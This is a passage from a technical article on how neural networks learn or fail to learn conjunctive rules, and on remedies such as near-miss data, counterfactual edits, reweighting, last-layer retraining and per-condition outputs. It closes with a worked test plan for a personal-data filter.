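The training data made it hard for the network to ignore a condition. Each input belonged to exactly one pair, so in a negative example every active input lacked its partner and was a near miss for its pair. In a second set of experiments, with groups of four conditions, the researchers built each negative by breaking one condition of a group. They also kept the number of active inputs between four and six in both classes, so counting them didn't help. Training errors began to appear when the number of groups reached the number of hidden neurons, in networks with 16, 32 or 64 of them. A network can therefore fail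 on conjunctions because it has too few hidden neurons, even when its training data includes near misses.

These toy models show that gradient descent can find circuits that use both conditions, even when the network is trained on a single label. But the network receives each condition as an input of 0 or 1, so the experiments don't show whether it would learn to detect "square" in pixels or "gives an address" in text.

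### Easy conditions take up more of the activations

The network described earlier, from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024), learned an easy property and a hard one equally well, but the easy one took up far more of its last hidden layer. The easy property was the value of one of 32 binary inputs, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on.

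The gap between easy and hard properties arises partly because the network learns the easy one first. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Hard properties also have more possible encodings. For example, a network can build XOR from different intermediate steps, so its activity may spread over patterns that a search for the final property misses. Counting all patterns in the relevant inputs, as well as training the hard property first, eliminated the gap. Properties present in 10% of examples also took up less of the activations than equally difficult ones present in half.

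When the researchers kept only the two strongest patterns of activity, accuracy on the easy property didn't drop, but accuracy on the hard one fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four. In their 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues note that even the individual units most closely tied to the hard property often carried a stronger signal about the easy one, so an analyst could easily link them to the wrong property.

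A network can make full use of a weak signal. Examples with and without a property differ in their average activations. Adding or subtracting that difference flipped the network's answer for that property on every test example and left the other answer unchanged. The hard property needed a smaller change because its signal was smaller.

The pattern is less clear in image tasks. When trained to name an object's colour, texture and shape, plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly and ResNets represented shape most strongly, although both learned colour fastest. When the images contained three objects and the labels were yes or no, the ResNets represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. How strongly a network represents a condition is therefore a poor guide to how hard the condition was to learn and to whether the output depends on it.

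### Removing a condition and watching the output

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) applied several kinds of test to the same conjunctions. Their pictures belonged to 18 classes with invented names, each combining one of three layouts, one of three shapes, and a clean or fuzzy outline. For example, a "dax" might be a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean outlines. They tested five image networks, three of them pretrained. A linear classifier on each network's final activations predicted the class, and separate linear probes predicted the layout, shape and outline.

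| Test | What a network must do to pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Name the right class when only one attribute of a picture changes | About 98% correct |
| Reuse | Let a probe for one attribute work on classes left out of its training | About 75% after the least varied training, higher with more classes |
| Separation | Lose one attribute without losing the others | Largely passed |
| Causation | Stop distinguishing classes by an attribute after its removal | All five networks failed |

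In the last two tests, the researchers found the direction that best separated the activations by a condition such as layout, and removed it. The layout probe then failed, as expected. But the class predictions still matched the true layout far more often than chance, so they evidently relied on something other than the signal the probe had found.

Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network may represent "oval and horizontal" as a separate unit, alongside "oval" and "horizontal", and that the classifier uses only the combined unit. This would resemble the kernel model that stored "red square" as a whole. They looked for signs that earlier layers detect the attributes and later ones combine them. The attributes became readable first, and the overall error rates were roughly consistent with this sequence. But until the final layer, the probes and the class predictions tended to be wrong on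 different pictures, so the result was inconclusive.

The removal may also have been incomplete. The researchers removed only the most prominent direction, and removing additional directions damaged all the attributes at once. If colour is stored along two directions, the output can still use one after the other is deleted. *Refit the Probe* therefore argues that deleting a single direction can't show whether a network needs a property. A researcher has to train a new probe after the deletion and check that it also fails to detect the property.

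*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) reports the same difficulty in language models. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the answer depended on two intermediate properties. Deleting both properties left accuracy mostly unchanged, and so did deleting the directions that encoded the answer itself. A model can't answer correctly without any information about the answer, so the deletion must have left some of that information in place.

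*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) recommends two more precise methods of deletion and sets out four checks. The property should be readable before deletion, deleting it should reduce task performance, the reduction should be larger than from deleting the same amount of random information, and restoring the property should restore performance. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that deleting information tests whether the output depends on it, while copying activations from another input tests whether the information is enough to change the output.

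Deletion tests need extra care with conjunctions, because colour should affect the output only when the shape is a square. If deleting colour perfectly makes a network treat every square as red, its accuracy falls only by the share of blue squares in the test set. When that share is small, a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network never used colour.

Copying activations between chosen cells avoids this because it applies the recolouring test inside the network. Copying a colour signal from a red square should make the output positive for a blue square but leave it negative for a blue circle.

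## Building training data so that every condition is learned

If a network has learned "red" instead of "red and square", its builder usually has to change the training data or add information that the combined label lacks. The most direct fix is to add the missing near misses, such as red circles labeled negative. Editing existing examples to create them is often easier than finding new ones.

### Editing one condition at a time

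Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid online workers to write near misses in text, as Winston's teacher had built them from toy blocks. Each worker edited a film review to reverse its verdict, keeping it coherent and changing nothing unnecessary. The original and its edited version form a counterfactual pair. Workers spent about five minutes on a review and earned $0.65 per edit. The whole study, which also covered pairs of sentences, cost $10,778.

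A small recurrent network trained on the original reviews correctly classified 79.3% of new original reviews but only 55.7% of edited ones. Training on both kinds raised these figures to 81.7% and 92.0%. But the combined set was twice as large, which may explain part of the gain. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) controlled for size on a sentence-pair task. Edited examples improved results on other datasets no more than the same number of ordinary examples, and sometimes made models less robust.

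Edits have been less controversial as tests. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines a contrast set as a group of labelled examples close to one starting example. A model passes only if it gets the whole group right. For "red and square", a set might contain a red square, a red circle and a blue square. A network that uses only colour gets two of the three pictures right in every such set, but passes none of them.

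Joshi and He (2021) found in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that training on edited examples can work poorly when the edits never change a useful feature. Suppose the editors turn red squares blue but never turn them into circles. The label changes within each pair while the shape stays the same, so shape looks irrelevant. Joshi and He prove for a linear model that an unedited useful feature becomes indistinguishable from a spurious one. The model can then do worse than one trained without any edits.

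Researchers tested the effect of training on a single type of edit by fine-tuning a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each training set had 1,400 examples. Compared with ordinary data, edits that only inserted words raised accuracy on new insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%, but lowered it from 69.3% to 55.0% on examples where the edit changed a negation. Including more types of edit in a training set of the same size improved accuracy on a different dataset. For a conjunctive rule, this means that the training data needs edits for every condition.

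Positive examples also need edits that leave the label alone. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, studied versions of CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits a picture. Several groups had trained CLIP on near-miss captions to make it more sensitive to details. The scores for one picture of brown grass show the side effect:

| Caption | Original CLIP | Trained on near misses | Trained on near misses and harmless rewordings |
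|---|---|---|---|
| "brown grass" | 0.236 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| "blue grass" (wrong) | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| "chestnut grass" | 0.249 | 0.134 | 0.241 |

Training on near misses taught the model to prefer "brown" to "blue", but also to reject "chestnut". It had apparently learned that any change to a caption makes it wrong. Performance dropped by up to 38.7% when the test included harmless rewordings, which people judged correctly 99% of the time. Kamath and colleagues reduced the problem by adding almost 600,000 such rewordings to the training data, but training on one kind, either synonyms or reordered phrases, didn't help with the other.

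The same thing could happen with "red and square" if every edit of a red square produces a negative. The network might learn to detect traces of editing instead of colour and shape. Changing the size or background of some red squares while keeping their positive label would counter this, and would also discourage the network from learning extra conditions. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a similar mixture for models that score language models' answers. Some pairs of answers differ in one relevant quality, and others differ only in irrelevant ways and count as ties.

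A robot experiment shows how much the two kinds of edit can depend on each other. In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned controllers that receive a camera picture and an instruction, such as picking up the yellow cube and placing it on the green plate. The demonstrations paired each of four cubes only with the plate of its own colour, which left 12 combinations for the test. The researchers kept the camera picture and changed either the current step of the instruction, such as which cube to pick up, or only a later step, such as which plate to use. When the current step changed, the method took the new target from another demonstration of that new step.

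With no changed instructions, one controller succeeded on 0.3% of the new combinations. Changing only later steps gave 0.4%, changing only the current step gave 14.7%, and changing both gave 84.2%. On a real robot, the full method succeeded in 43 of 60 attempts, compared with 9 for ordinary fine-tuning.

Software can now make many of these edits. *A Visual Leap in CLIP Compositionality Reasoning through Generation of Counterfactual Sets* (2025) reports that 99.6% of its generated pictures were correct when the edit changed an attribute, and 95.2% when it changed a relation between objects. Errors do more harm here than in ordinary data. If an edit fails to turn a red square into a circle, the picture still shows a red square but is labeled negative. *Macro* (2026) found that edited texts from a weaker generator lowered a classifier's accuracy by 0.8% on one dataset and 2.2% on another, while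 better edited texts raised it on both.

Even plenty of correct near misses may not be enough to teach a classifier every condition. In *COCOLogic-V2*, Steinmann, Wüst and colleagues (2026) collected photographs for ten rules, such as "a traffic light and a bicycle, bus or train". They listed the ways to satisfy each rule, then changed one part at a time to define 40 types of near miss. The training set of 25,000 photographs contained at least 500 examples of 26 of these types.

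A fine-tuned ResNet-50 scored 86.8% when positives and negatives counted equally, but only 40.5% on near misses. A small network given a perfect list of the objects in each photograph scored 94.3% on near misses, but 48.5% when a pretrained object detector supplied the list. The labels were therefore good enough to teach the rules, and the main difficulty was recognising the objects. Several of the rules involve counting, which makes them harder than plain conjunctions.

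### A label and an output for each condition

Condition labels directly train the classifier to recognize each condition. The builder trains one output for "red" and another for "square", then combines them with AND. Every picture, even a blue circle, provides information about both conditions. Each example needs one label per condition instead of a single label.

In *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) compared near misses for whole captions with near misses for each part. A caption such as "a dog on a skateboard" is a kind of conjunction, because both the dog and the skateboard have to be right. They tested whether a model prefers a correct short description to the same description with one wrong detail added, a choice that guessing would get right 50% of the time.

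CLIP scored only 34.0%, so a wrong detail usually raised the similarity it computed between caption and picture. A version trained on near misses for whole captions scored 53.8%. Kargi and colleagues split each caption into objects and relations and trained the model to prefer each part to a near miss of that part, for instance "brown horse" to "white horse". Their model scored 76.4%. On a second collection of pictures, it scored 66.2%, while the best rival, trained on whole captions, scored 67.5%. The rival had trained on that collection, so the comparison was not quite even.

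Earlier work compared combining separate outputs with training one classifier for the whole rule. In *Neural Algebra of Classifiers*, Santa Cruz, Fernando and colleagues (2018) tested three methods on conjunctions of attributes, such as "hooked beak and large wingspan". The first trained a separate classifier for each rule. The second multiplied the probabilities of the two conditions. The third trained a small network to turn the weights of the two conditions' classifiers into a classifier for the conjunction. This method could also build classifiers for rules that had no training examples.

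The scores are mean average precision, which measures how well a method ranks positives above negatives. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random ranking scores about 5 for the birds and 20 for the animals.

| Method | Birds, familiar rules | Birds, new rules | Animals, familiar rules | Animals, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier per rule | 22.9 | not possible | 94.9 | not possible |
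| Multiplied probabilities | 17.2 | 19.2 | 94.0 | 93.9 |
| Learned combination | 23.1 | 23.9 | 96.0 | 96.5 |

Multiplying the condition probabilities did clearly worse than a single classifier on birds and slightly worse on animals, where the condition classifiers were more accurate. Uncertainty about each condition accumulates in the product. If the classifiers assign a dim picture probabilities of 0.6 for "red" and 0.6 for "square", the product is 0.36, even though each condition probably holds. The learned combination avoided this loss, but unlike the single classifiers, it also adjusted the image features, so the table doesn't isolate the benefit of combining. The tests also used pictures from the same collections as training, so a single classifier could have ignored a condition in some of these rules without losing much accuracy.

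Multiplication works well if the separate outputs are accurate and their errors unrelated. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *When Rule Violations Are Rare*, tested it on rules known in advance, mostly of the form "if A, then B". Only examples in the A-only cell violate such a rule. They measured the chance that a random violation ranks above a random example that obeys the rule, which is 0.5 for guessing. Multiplied probabilities achieved 0.9995 on still pictures of simple objects. The result fell to 0.750 on videos of colliding objects, where one condition might be a collision and another its timing, and to 0.490 on everyday videos.

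Ascárate and colleagues also found a way to train on a case missing from their data. None of their training examples broke the rules, so a network trained on them in the ordinary way learned to report no violations and scored 0.500. They therefore built training examples, which they called chimeras, by mixing the internal features of two different inputs.

Suppose the training set for "red and square" has no blue squares. The combining network takes two inputs: the features used to judge colour and the features used to judge shape. During training, these can come from different pictures, such as a blue circle for colour and a red square for shape. The condition labels are then "blue" and "square", so the correct answer is negative. When the trained network is used, both inputs come from the same picture.

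This raised the score to 0.833 on the collision videos, 0.899 on photographs and 0.724 on everyday videos. A single network trained on chimeras, without separate steps for the parts of each rule, did almost as well, so the chimeras mattered much more than the network's structure. The method needs condition labels and a known rule, so it can't be used when only the combined label is available.

### More weight for rare cells

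If the training set already contains a few near misses, the builder can give each of them more weight. Suppose 50 of 10,000 pictures are red circles. To give the four cells equal influence, each red circle needs 50 times the weight of an average picture. A classifier that ignores shape then misclassifies a quarter of the total weight instead of 0.5%. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group-DRO) adjusts the weights during training, raising them for whichever cell currently has the highest loss.

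Reweighting trains every layer, so the network needn't already recognise shape, but the 50 red circles must vary enough to teach the condition. A flexible network can memorise them, and once their loss is near zero, multiplying it by 50 makes little difference. If a linear model can separate the classes, long training on the logistic loss leads to the same widest-margin boundary whatever the weights are. Reweighting therefore works best with early stopping or a penalty on large weights. It also magnifies labelling mistakes, because one mislabelled red circle counts as much as 50 ordinary errors.

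Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting (DFR), makes the stronger assumption that the last hidden layer already contains a usable signal for every condition. The builder trains a network normally, freezes everything except the output layer, and refits that layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each cell. Retraining takes little compute, and it greatly raised accuracy on the worst group in the digit-and-photograph experiments of Vasudeva and colleagues, where the assumption held. If the network has learned colour so much more than shape that the hidden layer contains no information about shape, a new output layer can't restore it. The builder can check for this before retraining by using a probe for each condition.

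*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) notes that standard corrections for spurious correlations assume someone has annotated the confounding property. For a conjunctive rule, the equivalent annotation records which conditions each example meets. DFR needs it only for its small balanced set, whereas Group-DRO needs it for the whole training set.

Neither method helps with an empty cell. If there are no red circles, reweighting can't give them any influence, and the balanced set can't include them. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) adds that both methods also struggle when the rare groups are very small. A builder who finds 20 red circles can use them to retrain the last layer, but it is then the new pictures that fill the gap.

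### Learning several rules and asking which is right

When the labels fit several rules, another option is to learn more than one of them. DivDis, short for "diversify and disambiguate", trains several output layers on a shared network. All of them have to fit the labelled examples, while an extra loss term makes their predictions on unlabelled examples as independent as possible. A person then labels a few examples on which the predictions differ, and the method keeps the output layer that best fits those labels.

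Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, of the company Aligned AI, demonstrated a related approach called concept extrapolation. They recreated an apocryphal story about a military tank detector by training a network on pictures of tanks in bright light and empty forests in dim light. The network sorted new pictures by brightness. Their method used unlabelled pictures to find a second rule that also fitted the training labels. A person could see which rule was about tanks from just the two pictures on which the rules disagreed most. They gave no accuracy figures for the demonstration, so it's hard to tell how reliable the method is.

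The company also released a benchmark of smiling and unsmiling faces with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across them. In the labelled pictures, the word always matches the expression. The unlabelled set includes some mismatches, such as a smiling face marked "SAD". An algorithm has to produce one classifier for the words and another for the expressions. Two copies of a word classifier would average 75% on a balanced test, because they would be right about every word and half of the expressions. The company's own method reached 92%. DivDis worked best when about half of the unlabelled pictures were mismatches, which is hard to achieve if the combination missing from the labelled pictures is rare in practice.

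One critic objected that the benchmark no longer tests how a classifier copes with unfamiliar data, because the unlabelled set already contains the mismatches and the algorithm can train on them. In principle, the algorithm could sort the pictures into four clusters and use the labelled examples to identify two of them. The benchmark's makers agreed that the unlabelled set looks like a training set, but said they meant it to represent pictures a deployed system collects, so that the system can notice when its original labels have become ambiguous. This use seems realistic, since unlabelled pictures are often easy to collect. The objection still identifies a limit, because the method needs examples from the missing cell, even if nobody has labelled them.

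Conjunctive rules pose a further problem, because the right answer may be none of the rules the method has learned. Suppose the labelled data have only red squares and blue circles, and the two outputs learn "red" and "square". A person looks at a red circle and labels it negative. If the method now discards "red" and keeps "square", it drops the colour condition. It also has to ask about a blue square:

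| Label for a red circle | Label for a blue square | Rule that fits |
|---|---|---|
| negative | negative | "red and square" |
| positive | negative | "red" |
| negative | positive | "square" |
| positive | positive | "red or square" |

If both labels are negative, the builder should keep both outputs and combine them with AND. For a conjunction of n conditions, this takes one question per condition, provided the outputs have separated the conditions correctly.

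### Naming the conditions in a prompt

A language model can also be told the conditions in words. In the experiments on 37 text properties, the researchers added an instruction to each fine-tuning example. One instruction told the model to classify a passage by how many specific figures it contained and to ignore everything else. Adding instructions moved the fine-tuned model towards the named property in the large majority of 1,326 tests, with almost no downside. With a larger, 27-billion-parameter model, it worked even for lying, previously one of the hardest properties to learn.

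Naming a property in the prompt has limits as a remedy, even for fine-tuned models. It weakened some of the strongest properties, such as replacing letters with digits. The experiments also named only one property at a time. For a conjunctive rule, naming one condition and telling the model to ignore everything else would mean telling it to ignore the other conditions, so the prompt should list all the conditions and state that all of them must hold.

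A model can state a rule and still apply it badly. Steinmann and colleagues gave several large models 8 positive and 16 negative photographs for each rule, then had them write down a rule and use it to classify new photographs. Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 80.5% of near misses but only 65.9% of positives, and GPT-5.5 on 74.3% and 56.3%. Stronger models have appeared since. A program that searched for rules using perfect lists of objects scored about 90% on both kinds of photograph, so much of the difficulty again came from finding and recognising the relevant objects.

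### A test plan for three conditions

Suppose a filter should flag a message only if it contains a private person's full name, home address and phone number. These three conditions give eight combinations: one positive in which all three hold, three near misses in which two hold, three in which only one holds, and one in which none does.

A training set of 10,000 messages could have 5,000 positives, 1,000 of each near miss and 500 from each of the other four cells. A classifier that ignored any one condition would misclassify 10% of the training messages. Each condition should fail in several ways. For example, some messages could have no address, and others the address of a shop. Properties that don't affect the label, such as tone and length, should vary in the same way in every cell.

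The test starts from 300 new positive messages, half of them angry and half calm. An editor makes four versions of each:

- one in the opposite tone, which stays positive
- one without a private person's full name
- one without that person's home address
- one without their phone number

Half of the near misses should fail the condition in a way that never appeared in training, such as by giving a hospital's address instead of a home address. The 1,200 edits would cost $1,320 at the rates Kaushik and colleagues paid, which were $0.65 per edit and $0.15 for each of three checks. Adding 100 messages from each of the remaining four cells completes the test.

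The table shows the accuracy in each cell for six rules the network might have learned. The last column shows the accuracy on an ordinary test set with the same mixture as the training set, assuming half of the positives are angry.

| Learned rule | Angry positives | Calm positives | Name missing | Address missing | Phone missing | Other negatives | Ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
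| All three conditions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Name and address | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Address only | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| At least two conditions | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| All three, in an angry tone | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| All three or none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 95% |

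A network that checks only for an address gets the same ordinary score as one that requires a name, a phone number, an address and an angry tone, but the two need different training data. The first needs more messages that lack only a name or only a phone number, and the second needs more calm messages that contain all three items. If a network rejects messages with a shop's address but accepts those with a hospital's, it needs more kinds of address in training. The builder should therefore look at the lowest cell score, not the average, and score familiar and unfamiliar near misses separately.

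If a classifier makes no errors on 300 messages in a near-miss cell, the builder can be 95% confident that its true error rate on such messages is below 1%. Some test cells in COCOLogic-V2 contain only three photographs, and a classifier that guessed at random would get all three right one time in eight.

Each original message and its four edits also form a contrast set. A network that classifies 95% of messages correctly, with independent errors, would get all five right in only 77% of the sets. If all its errors involve one condition, its score on complete sets will be close to its score in the near-miss cell for that condition.

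The builder should train the filter with several random seeds, since some runs may learn all three conditions and others only two. The builder should also test the filter on a sample of ordinary messages before use. Near misses are far more common in the edited set than in real traffic, so results on that set can't show how many of the filter's flags will be wrong.
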